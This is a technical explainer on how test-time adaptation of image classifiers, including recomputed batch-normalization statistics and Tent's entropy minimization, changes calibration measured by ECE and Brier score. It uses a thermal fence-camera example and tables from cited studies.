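# How test-time adaptation affects the calibration of perception models

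## Confidence, calibration and adapting a model in use

Test-time adaptation methods change a trained model while it is in use, based on the unlabeled inputs it receives. In perception models, which turn images or other sensor readings into labels, the usual aim is to recover accuracy lost when conditions differ from those in training. These models also attach a probability to each label, and many systems act on that probability. Adaptation changes the probabilities as well as the labels, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them much worse.

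Suppose a classifier labels each warm shape in thermal camera footage of a fence line as a person, a vehicle or an animal. Its confidence is the probability it gives to its top label. The operators have set a handoff threshold of 0.9, so the system handles detections at or above 0.9 by itself and passes the rest to a human. They presumably judged that an error rate of at most one in ten was tolerable without a human check. That judgment holds only if detections with a confidence of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, the system still handles them by itself, and no human checks the extra errors.

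In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) described the same arrangement for medicine, with doctors taking over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) warned that a confident mistake could be disastrous if it skips a physician's review. Confidence that is too low is also a problem, though a more visible one, because the operator has to review many cases that the model had right.

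### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident where it falls short.

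No finite set of predictions can test this at every value of $p$. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions and $|B_m|$ the number that fall in bin $m$. Take 100 invented detections from the thermal camera:

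| Confidence bin | Detections | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.00 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.105, or 10.5%. The bottom row matters most to the operators because its fifty detections clear the threshold. With an average confidence of 0.95, two or three of them should be errors, but ten are.

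ECE doesn't show which bins are miscalibrated or in which direction. A model with a perfectly calibrated top bin and badly calibrated lower bins could also have an ECE of 0.105, yet its miscalibration would hardly affect this system. An underconfident model could have the same ECE too, because the formula takes absolute values. The result also depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, so a small difference in ECE between two papers means little.

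More seriously, a useless model can have a perfect ECE. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that a model is perfectly calibrated if it ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies. If 60% of the warm shapes are animals, 30% people and 10% vehicles, a camera that outputs "animal, 0.6" every time has no calibration error, even though it can't distinguish animals from people or vehicles.

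The Brier score catches this. For one prediction over $K$ classes it is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label:

$$\text{BS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

with $y_k$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is better. If the camera gives 0.90 to "person" and 0.05 to each of the others, it scores 0.015 when the shape is a person and 1.715 when it is an animal. A hedged prediction of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 scores 0.375 when right and 0.875 when wrong. The camera that always returns the class frequencies averages 0.54. (Some authors divide by the number of classes. Ovadia and colleagues do so in their formula, though their ImageNet scores, mostly between 0.5 and 0.95 over 1,000 classes, are far too large for the division to have taken place.)

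As Ovadia and colleagues note, the Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the true labels are. Resolution measures how far individual predictions depart from the overall class frequencies, and reliability measures miscalibration. An adaptation method that makes a model more accurate can therefore lower its Brier score while making its calibration worse, so evaluating adaptation requires both the Brier score and a separate measure of calibration.

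### Distribution shift and corrupted images

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) distinguish several kinds in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same, as when a driving model trained in clear weather is used in fog or snow. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, as when a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients is used in a region where the disease is common. Under concept shift, the correct labels for the same inputs change. Their example is a road surface whose features indicate "safe" when dry and "unsafe" when wet. Pure concept shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so unlabeled inputs give an adaptation method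 no information about the change. Most work on test-time adaptation concerns covariate shift.

The standard way to produce covariate shift is to corrupt ordinary test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Most types imitate problems that occur in real cameras. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise comes from bit errors, motion blur from a fast-moving camera, and frost from ice crystals on the lens. The benchmark's rules discourage training on the corruptions, so that they stay unfamiliar to the model.

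CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to two sets of small images, which have 10 and 100 classes respectively and 10,000 test images each. Hendrycks and Dietterich also designed one extra corruption for each group of corruptions, which is why some studies count 19 types and others 15 or 16.

These benchmarks suit calibration research well because the true labels are known, so researchers can compute the ECE, and because they can vary the severity of the corruption. But fog generated by an algorithm only crudely approximates real fog. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, caution that findings on synthetic corruptions may not hold under realistic shifts, and note that most studies of calibration under shift had used only synthetic corruptions.

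### Fixed models under shift

Even a model that never adapts has a calibration problem when conditions change. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested residual networks, a common convolutional design, on 80 corrupted versions each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew. For the plain CIFAR-10 model, the median expected calibration error (ECE) over the corrupted sets was 0.127, and a quarter of the sets had an ECE of 0.288 or more. The corresponding ImageNet figures were 0.102 and 0.164. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020), which shares several authors with the earlier study, reports that the models were wrong with disproportionately high confidence.

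Temperature scaling, the usual fix for poor calibration, was unreliable under distribution shift. It divides a model's raw scores by one number, chosen on labeled held-out data, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it reduced the median ECE to 0.049, but a quarter of the results still had an ECE of 0.180 or higher. Evidently, a temperature that works well for clear images works poorly for badly damaged ones. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks did better, with a median of 0.037 and an upper quartile of 0.110.

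Any test of adaptation has to compare the adapted and unadapted models on the same shifted data, to separate the effect of adapting from the effect of the shift. Suppose the thermal camera's model has an ECE of 0.03 in clear weather and 0.12 in fog after adapting. If the unadapted model has an ECE of 0.25 in the same fog, adaptation has cut the ECE by about half, even though the error is still higher than in clear weather.

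Baseline calibration has changed since 2019. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration decays more slowly under corruption in newer designs such as the Vision Transformer, which doesn't use convolution. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested a still newer group (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and found these models underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, against 0.038 for the less accurate Vision Transformer. As in earlier tests, shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every design. Because the newer models started out underconfident, this brought their confidence closer to their accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a freshly collected test set. Their ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older models rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

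So a fixed model under shift is not necessarily badly overconfident, and the effect of adaptation probably depends on the model's initial calibration. A method that raises confidence could improve calibration in an underconfident model but worsen it in an overconfident one. The effect of temperature scaling also depends on initial calibration. It improved the newer models' calibration on clean images, but under the two most severe levels of corruption it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction.

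Results are less consistent outside the ImageNet family. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including changes of hospital scanner and tissue stain. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. However, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation, in the four biomedical collections they studied.

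A single average can also hide changes in calibration over time. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran a model with fixed weights through 15 corruption types in turn and measured ECE over a sliding window. ECE fluctuated substantially as the corruption changed. It was near 20% for both the first and last 1,000 images, but their plots of accuracy against confidence differed markedly. Among predictions accepted at a confidence threshold of 0.9, the error rate would have been different in each set.

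### What adaptation may use, and for how long

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) defines a strict version of the problem, called fully test-time adaptation. The method can use only the trained model and the unlabeled inputs that arrive during use. It has no access to the training data, which the model's supplier may have withheld for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit. By contrast, fine-tuning needs labels from the new conditions, and domain adaptation needs the old training data alongside the new inputs. In practice, the rule against using training data is looser than the rule against using labels. Maharana and colleagues mention several methods that keep a very small amount of training data to guide adaptation.

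Test-time adaptation methods vary widely in what they change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that update normalization statistics, a few selected layers, small added modules or text prompts, or the whole network. Other methods leave all the weights unchanged and store recent examples in an external memory that the system consults when it predicts.

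The calibration problem stems from the missing labels. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, but without labels an adapting system can observe only its confidence. It can raise that confidence without being able to check directly whether the increase is justified. Niu and colleagues add that the problem is circular, because methods that learn from the model's own confidence need the model to still be reasonably calibrated on the new inputs. Otherwise, they can reinforce confident mistakes.

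How long an adaptation lasts matters as much as what it changes. In episodic adaptation, the system adapts to one input, makes its prediction and returns to the original model; *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) uses the term for adapting to one batch. A bad update affects only the predictions for that input or batch. In online adaptation, updates carry over along a stream of inputs from one new condition, such as a week of steady fog. The model can gather evidence over many images, but its confidence on each image depends on the earlier ones, so the same image may clear the confidence threshold early in the week but not later.

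In continual adaptation, conditions change during use, for example from fog to rain to glare. The model isn't told when they change, and it is never reset. Maharana and colleagues warn that the model can lose what it learned in training, and that early errors can feed into later updates and compound. The usual test presents the 15 corruption types in sequence, with 10,000 images of each for the CIFAR sets and 5,000 for ImageNet-C. Some researchers repeat the sequence ten times. Real streams are less orderly. For example, consecutive frames from a car show much the same objects, so a batch of them can misrepresent the wider mix of classes.

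Most of these methods involve batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal values by a mean and variance computed over a group of inputs, then applies a learned scale and offset. An ordinary deployed model keeps using the mean and variance from training, even when new images produce quite different internal values.

Entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. With natural logarithms, it is zero when all the probability is on one class, about 0.39 for the camera's prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and about 1.10 when the three classes are equally likely.

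Some methods only recompute the mean and variance on the incoming images, while Wang and colleagues' Tent also adjusts the scale and offset to reduce entropy.

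## Recomputing batch-normalization statistics on new images

The simplest form of adaptation changes none of the learned weights. In 2020, Nado and colleagues replaced only the means and variances stored in a network's batch-normalization layers with those of the current batch of test images. They called this prediction-time batch normalization, and it requires changing one line of code.

A convolutional network's internal values come in channels, each of which records how strongly one learned feature appears at each position in the image. For a value $x$ in channel $c$, the layer computes

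$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the channel's mean and variance over all images in the group and all positions, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The learned scale and offset then apply as before.

Suppose one channel in the thermal camera's network had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training. On a hot afternoon the ground is warm, and the channel's mean rises to 5 and its standard deviation to 2. Normalizing with the stored statistics turns a value of 7 into (7 − 2)/1 = 5, while normalizing with the batch's own statistics turns it into (7 − 5)/2 = 1. In training, the later layers often received values near 1 but almost never received a 5.

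### Why calibration improved on corrupted images

Recomputing the statistics helps partly because it returns the normalized values to the range the network saw in training. Nado and colleagues recorded the output of the normalization layers in ResNet-20, a small residual network, on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With stored statistics, many values from corrupted images fell outside the training range, where there is no reason to expect the later layers to produce sensible labels or confidence. Recomputing the statistics brought most of these values back into range.

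They also found that the Brier score worsened as the values in the last hidden layer moved away from their training distribution. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because severe corruption would cause both. In a more informative ablation, they recomputed the statistics in only the last normalization layer, and the results were worse than with stored statistics in every layer. Apparently the correction has to start in the early layers, before the mismatch compounds.

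Returning values to a familiar range doesn't guarantee good calibration, because the values of a badly blurred image could still land in a part of that range where the network is highly confident. Nado and colleagues found that recomputed values tended to land where the network is less confident. On ImageNet-C, recomputing made the predictions of ResNet-50, a larger residual network, slightly less confident, and predictions at a given confidence were more often right. Both changes narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. The researchers suggest that the values land in the less confident region because recomputing matches each channel's mean and variance to the training distribution, but not the way channels vary together.

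The batch variance also acts somewhat like a temperature. On the hot afternoon the layer divides by 2 instead of 1, which halves the spread of its output. If the final scores were halved too, scores of 4 and 0 for two classes would become 2 and 0, and confidence in the top class would drop from 0.98 to 0.88, just below the camera's handoff threshold. A corruption that flattens contrast should shrink the variance, and dividing by a smaller number raises confidence. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, this needs no labels, because the temperature comes from each batch. The analogy is loose because the divisor differs between channels and layers, so it can also change the predicted class.

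Nado and colleagues manually adjusted this temperature by raising $\epsilon$ on clean test images. This noticeably improved the calibration of single networks, but accuracy collapsed once $\epsilon$ was more than about 100 times its default.

### The gains and the batch size they require

The main experiments used CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. The batches held 500 images for CIFAR-10-C and 100 for ImageNet-C. Recomputing the statistics made single networks more accurate and better calibrated on both benchmarks, and it did better than temperature scaling with stored statistics. An ensemble of ten networks with recomputed statistics gave the most stable results on CIFAR-10-C, and its Brier score hardly changed as the corruption grew more severe.

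On ImageNet-C, however, recomputing made the ensemble's ECE worse, even though the ensemble had the best accuracy and Brier score. Nado and colleagues attribute this to the number of bins. Another possibility is that averaging ten networks had already lowered confidence enough, and recomputing lowered it further, making the ensemble underconfident. The ensemble's ECE also rose on ImageNet-V2, from 0.020 to 0.026, which fits that explanation.

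*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) independently confirmed the accuracy gain. It recomputed the statistics of 25 pretrained networks, and all 25 became more accurate on ImageNet-C. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The paper didn't measure calibration.

At the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, increasing the batch size beyond about 100 images improved the Brier score only marginally. The statistics don't have to come from the images being classified. When Nado and colleagues computed them on the first batch of each corrupted set and reused them for the rest, performance fell only slightly. An operator could do the same so that later predictions don't depend on which other images are in the batch. But each set contained a single corruption at a single severity, so the result is little evidence of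 how well this would work if the weather changed after the first batch.

### Lower calibration error with worse predictions

The benefits were much less clear on photographs that nobody had corrupted. Nado and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2, and another convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that its makers selected because classifiers get them wrong. (The Brier scores below undo the researchers' division by 1,000 classes.)

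| Test set | Statistics | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Stored | 62.02% | 0.085 | 0.514 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Recomputed | 58.32% | 0.065 | 0.547 |
| ImageNet-A | Stored | 1.80% | 0.407 | 1.252 |
| ImageNet-A | Recomputed | 1.87% | 0.290 | 1.148 |

On ImageNet-V2, ECE improved by almost a quarter, but accuracy fell by nearly four points. If the network was overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence must have fallen from about 70.5% to 64.8%. In that case, ECE improved because confidence fell more than accuracy did. Someone who looked only at ECE would have adopted the change despite the loss of accuracy.

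The loss of accuracy isn't surprising, because ImageNet-V2 closely resembles the training data. The stored statistics, which come from more than a million images, are still about right, and a small batch can only estimate them less precisely. *TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images, where recomputing the statistics on batches of 200 raised a network's error from 4.92% to 6.41%. A camera that recomputes its statistics all year would therefore probably be slightly less accurate in clear weather.

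On ImageNet-A both calibration measures improved, but the network remained far too confident. By the same calculation, its average confidence fell from roughly 42% to 31%, while it was right less than 2% of the time. Schneider and colleagues argue that in such cases the problem lies in the learned features, which new means and variances can't repair.

Recomputing the statistics can hurt models that were pretrained on very large datasets. When Nado and colleagues tried it on Noisy Student, an ImageNet classifier also trained on 300 million other images, both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-C got worse. They suspect that the larger training set already contained many images resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics represented them better than statistics from a small batch could. Schneider and colleagues saw the same pattern in accuracy, which they measured by mean corruption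 error, a network's errors as a percentage of those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For a ResNeXt-101 network trained on ImageNet alone, recomputing reduced this error from 66.6% to 56.7%. After pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same network had an error of about 51.7% with or without recomputing, and a larger version's error rose from 45.7% to 47.3%.

Results on corrupted benchmarks are a poor guide to results under natural shifts. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* that expected calibration error (ECE) on tissue slides rose by 0.010 on average.

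### Small batches and batches of one class

The batch mean and variance are noisy estimates when computed from few images. With a single image, the layer subtracts that image's own mean from each channel, which removes much of what distinguishes the image from others.

Schneider and colleagues' remedy is to blend the stored statistics (subscript $s$) with those of the test batch (subscript $t$):

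$$w = \frac{n}{n + N}, \qquad \bar{\mu} = (1 - w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = (1 - w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the test batch, $n$ is the number of images in it, and $N$ is the number of images the training statistics count as. With $n$ and $N$ both at 16, the camera's channel has a blended mean of 3.5 and a variance of 2.5. The value of 7 becomes about 2.2, which is between the 5 and the 1 obtained by using only one set of statistics. Without blending, ResNet-50 needed about eight images per batch to beat the unadapted model on ImageNet-C. With $N$ = 16, a single image was enough to reduce the mean corruption error from 76.7% to 71.4%.

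Lim and colleagues measured the effect of batch size on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, where the unadapted network had an error of 18.27%:

| Images per batch | Error, batch statistics only | Error, blended statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.49% | 12.21% |
| 16 | 17.10% | 12.89% |
| 4 | 26.28% | 14.51% |
| 1 | 90.00% | 16.14% |

Random guessing over ten classes would give an error of 90%. Blending in the stored statistics was better at every batch size, including 200, so they are worth keeping even for large batches. The usual tests tend not to show this weakness. Maharana and colleagues note that batches of 200 are common on the CIFAR benchmarks and call the reliance on batch size unrealistic.

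A large batch can also produce misleading statistics if most of it shows the same thing. Suppose the camera films a crowd, and the channel from the earlier example responds to upright human shapes. Its values cluster around 7 because there are people everywhere, not because of the weather. The batch mean is 7, so normalization turns a value of 7 into 0 and removes the channel's evidence for "person". The layer cannot distinguish a change in conditions from a change in content using the mean alone.

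Lim and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10-C images by class before forming batches of 200. The adapted model's error rose from 14.49% to 77.60%, more than four times that of the unadapted model. Their method blends batch and stored statistics, using a weight for each channel learned from training images distorted to simulate a shift. It used mostly batch statistics in the early layers and mostly stored ones in the deep layers. This reduced the error on the sorted images to 35.75%, still almost twice that of the unadapted model. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) likewise reports that later layers are more sensitive to changed class proportions, and proposes adapting only some channels.

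Both experiments measured error rates but not calibration. Still, a network that is wrong 77.6% of the time is calibrated only if its average confidence drops to about 22%, and recomputing the statistics does not ensure that.

Batches that mix several conditions are a milder problem. With all 15 corruptions shuffled together, Lim and colleagues measured an error of 14.99% at batch size 200, barely above the 14.49% for one corruption at a time. On ImageNet-C, though, Schneider and colleagues found that shuffling removed nearly all of the gain in accuracy, with an error of 61.1% for stored statistics and 60.9% for recomputed ones. Nado and colleagues found that recomputed statistics gave better calibration than stored ones even when all 19 corruptions were mixed, so recomputing may improve calibration even when it hardly improves accuracy.

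In all these cases, the model's confidence on an image depends on the other images in its batch. The same image of a person at the fence could get a confidence of 0.93 in one batch and 0.86 in another. An opponent who can add images to the batch can exploit this.

### Later work and models without batch normalization

Many newer methods still recompute the statistics. According to *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026), this step brings most of the gain that adaptation methods achieve on networks with batch normalization. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) supports this, because its more elaborate method performed worse overall with the statistics fixed at their training values. A study of a new method should therefore compare it with plain recomputation as well as with the unadapted model,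 as *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) does.

Recomputing the statistics also adds little processing time. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) timed adaptation methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Recomputing raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.2% to 31.7%, while the time per batch of 64 rose from 38.7 to 41.1 milliseconds. Methods that also update weights were more accurate but took at least 97 milliseconds. When new batches arrived as fast as the unadapted network could process them, those methods had to skip so many batches that recomputation alone classified the most images correctly. On defocus blur, however, recomputing lowered accuracy from 17.91% to 15.10%.

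How much recomputing the statistics helps also depends on the starting weights. Sreeram and colleagues found that it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on impulse noise from 2.64% to 16.67%. In *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025), it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on the same corruption from 21.94% to 13.80%. The second network was presumably trained in a way that made it robust to noise, and replacing its statistics removed some of that robustness, much as with Noisy Student.

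Many current models have no batch normalization. Vision Transformers use layer normalization, which computes its mean and variance within each image, and some convolutional networks use group normalization, which does the same for groups of channels. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) argues that such layers suit test-time adaptation better because they don't depend on how images are batched. But these layers have no stored statistics to correct. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with group normalization had a mean corruption error of 72.4%. The batch-normalization version had an error of 76.7% with stored statistics and 62.2% with recomputed ones.

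*Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any normalization layer by matching the whole distribution of each channel. The method records 101 percentiles per channel on 10,000 training images. It then computes the same percentiles on the test batch and replaces each value with the training value at the same percentile. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with batches of 512, this raised accuracy from 32.6% to 37.3% for a ResNet-50 with group normalization and from 40.6% to 45.9% for a Vision Transformer. Under mild corruption and with batches of 128, the ResNet lost 1.6 points of accuracy. The study reports no calibration results. Since the method forces every batch into the full training distribution, a batch of one class should distort its output too.

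Murphy and colleagues measured calibration for their method, NEO, which adjusts the embedding, the list of numbers that a Vision Transformer passes to its final classification layer. NEO keeps a running average of the embeddings of all test images so far and subtracts it from each new one. This works because a corruption shifts most embeddings in roughly the same direction, while clean embeddings average close to zero (exactly zero, under idealized assumptions about training). With 512 images per corruption, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 55.6% to 59.2%. Across the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets, ECE improved or stayed the same in nine and got worse in three.

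This relates to the temperature effect because, under the same assumptions, the length of an embedding affects the confidence of a prediction but not the predicted class. Under Gaussian noise, subtracting the average brought the lengths closer to those of clean images. This would tend to bring confidence closer to its clean level too, whether or not accuracy had recovered to match.

NEO also seems less sensitive to an uneven mix of classes. After adapting to images of only one class, the model was over 3 points more accurate on the other 999 classes of ImageNet-C. However, the test left out the class used for adaptation, and a camera facing a crowd has to recognize the class that fills its view. Subtracting the average embedding of a crowd could still remove some of the evidence for "person".

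## Minimizing entropy on corrupted images

The Tent method of Wang and colleagues recomputes the normalization statistics too, but it also adjusts a few weights on each batch to make its predictions more certain. Niu and colleagues describe entropy as still a widely used signal in 2026, although many later methods add safeguards. On corrupted images, Tent usually leaves a network with batch normalization better calibrated than it would be without adaptation. Most of that improvement generally comes from the recomputed statistics, and the entropy updates tend to erode it as they accumulate.

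### How Tent works

Before it starts, Tent discards the stored means and variances. It freezes every weight except the scale and offset that each normalization layer applies to each channel, which together make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. It then repeats four steps:

1. It normalizes a batch of images with the batch's own statistics and outputs a prediction for each image.
2. It averages the entropy of those predictions.
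3. It calculates how this average would change with each scale and offset, and moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. It goes on to the next batch with the adjusted values.

The model makes its predictions for each batch before updating on it, so the update affects only later batches. Updating also takes extra memory: Han, Yang and Kim (2025), in *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation*, measured a peak of 1,546 MB for Tent and 453 MB for recomputing the statistics alone.

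Wang and colleagues adjusted so few weights to keep adaptation stable. In fully test-time adaptation, the weights are the only remaining record of the training data, and changing all of them could erase it. In *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, Zhou and Levine (2021) tried minimizing entropy over the whole network without constraining the weights to stay near their starting values. Accuracy fell close to zero on many ImageNet-C corruptions.

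### Certainty as a substitute for labels

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because it correlates with error. On CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and loss. They concluded that certainty can be used in place of the missing labels.

Across one model's predictions, higher confidence correlates with higher accuracy, but Tent relies on the stronger assumption that raising confidence improves accuracy. The thermal camera's detections at 0.95 are presumably right more often than its detections at 0.60, but pushing a detection from 0.60 to 0.95 doesn't by itself make it more likely to be right. The update has to improve the features behind the prediction, and sometimes it does. Because all images share the same scales and offsets, a change that makes shapes in fog look more like the ones the network recognizes easily can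 also correct some labels.

Zhou and Levine justify minimizing entropy more carefully. They assume that the new images have clear labels. A shape in the fog, for example, is either a person or an animal, even if it is hard to tell which. If so, the right classifier would be nearly certain about every image, and a classifier that is uncertain about the new images is less plausible than one that isn't. But many different classifiers could be equally certain while assigning different labels. Zhou and Levine therefore expect any single one to be overconfident, and they average the predictions of several to recover the uncertainty.

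As a way to raise accuracy, Tent worked. Wang and colleagues reported these error rates at the highest severity:

| Benchmark | Unadapted | Statistics alone | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |

Tent's error on ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, was 44.0%, the best result on that benchmark in 2020. The error was 49.9% with recomputed statistics and 47.4% for the best specially trained network in the comparison. On one hard shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

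Recomputing the statistics accounts for most of these gains. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) measured all three on the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C with a wide residual network. Recomputing the statistics raised accuracy by 12.17 points on average and Tent raised it by 13.29, so the entropy updates added about one point. Tent gained 28 points on noise but only 5 on weather, which matters most for outdoor cameras. It was less accurate than the unadapted model in six or seven conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus. The unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate in those conditions.

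### Why lower entropy means higher confidence

A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising one score raises that class's probability and lowers the others:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_k} = p_j(\delta_{jk} - p_k)$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Applying this to $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ gives

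$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_j (\log p_j + 1)\, p_j(\delta_{jk} - p_k) = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

A step that lowers entropy moves each score against this gradient, so it raises the score of every class with $\log p_k$ above $-H$ and lowers the other scores.

Suppose the camera's network gives a warm shape the scores 2, 1 and 0. The entropy is 0.83, so a class needs a log probability above −0.83 to gain. Only "person" has one:

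| Class | Score | Probability | Log probability | Gradient | Score after a step of size 1 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 0.67 | −0.41 | −0.28 | 2.28 | 0.75 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.24 | −1.41 | +0.14 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Vehicle | 0 | 0.09 | −2.41 | +0.14 | −0.14 | 0.07 |

One step raises confidence from 0.67 to 0.75, and more steps would take it toward 1. Confidence rises by the same amount even if the shape is really a deer, because the formula doesn't use the true label.

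When two classes are nearly tied, the step can raise the probability of both. If the model assigns 0.45 to "person", 0.44 to "animal" and 0.11 to "vehicle", the step raises the first two and lowers the third. It raises "person" slightly more than "animal", since it widens the top class's lead however small that lead is.

The gradient of the entropy vanishes when the probabilities are all equal and when one of them is 1, so it is largest for predictions in between. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the scores peaks at a confidence of about 0.82. The camera's detections near this confidence now go to a human, but a modest rise would take them past the threshold of 0.9.

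*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) uses a symmetry to explain why minimizing entropy doesn't check whether labels are correct. With two classes, entropy depends on the size of the difference between the scores but not on its sign. Two models that are equally confident on every image but give opposite labels to some of them therefore have the same entropy, so minimizing it can't favor the more accurate model.

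Tent changes the scores only through parameters shared by all images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the top class, but argue that optimizing the shared parameters over a whole batch prevents it. Sharing does stop Tent from setting each image's scores separately, but some shortcuts work on every image at once. For example, doubling all the scores turns (2, 1, 0) into (4, 2, 0), which raises confidence from 0.67 to 0.87 and lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 without changing the predicted label.

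Tent adjusts few weights, but they are enough to scale up the classifier's scores. In a wide residual network, only two steps come between the last normalization layer and the classifier. One sets negative values to zero and the other takes an average. Doubling that layer's scales and offsets would therefore double every score, except for the part that comes from the classifier's fixed biases. This has the same effect as temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.5. But Tent has no labels for choosing the right temperature, and lowering the temperature always reduces entropy, whatever the accuracy.

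Part of a real update changes the features in ways that correct some predicted labels, and the rest only makes the predictions more confident.

### Confidence that climbs along the stream

Nam and colleagues kept the shift constant to isolate the effect of the entropy updates. They ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise and compared calibration at the start and end of the stream. The calibration error roughly tripled as the model became more overconfident, and it rose steadily when measured over a sliding window.

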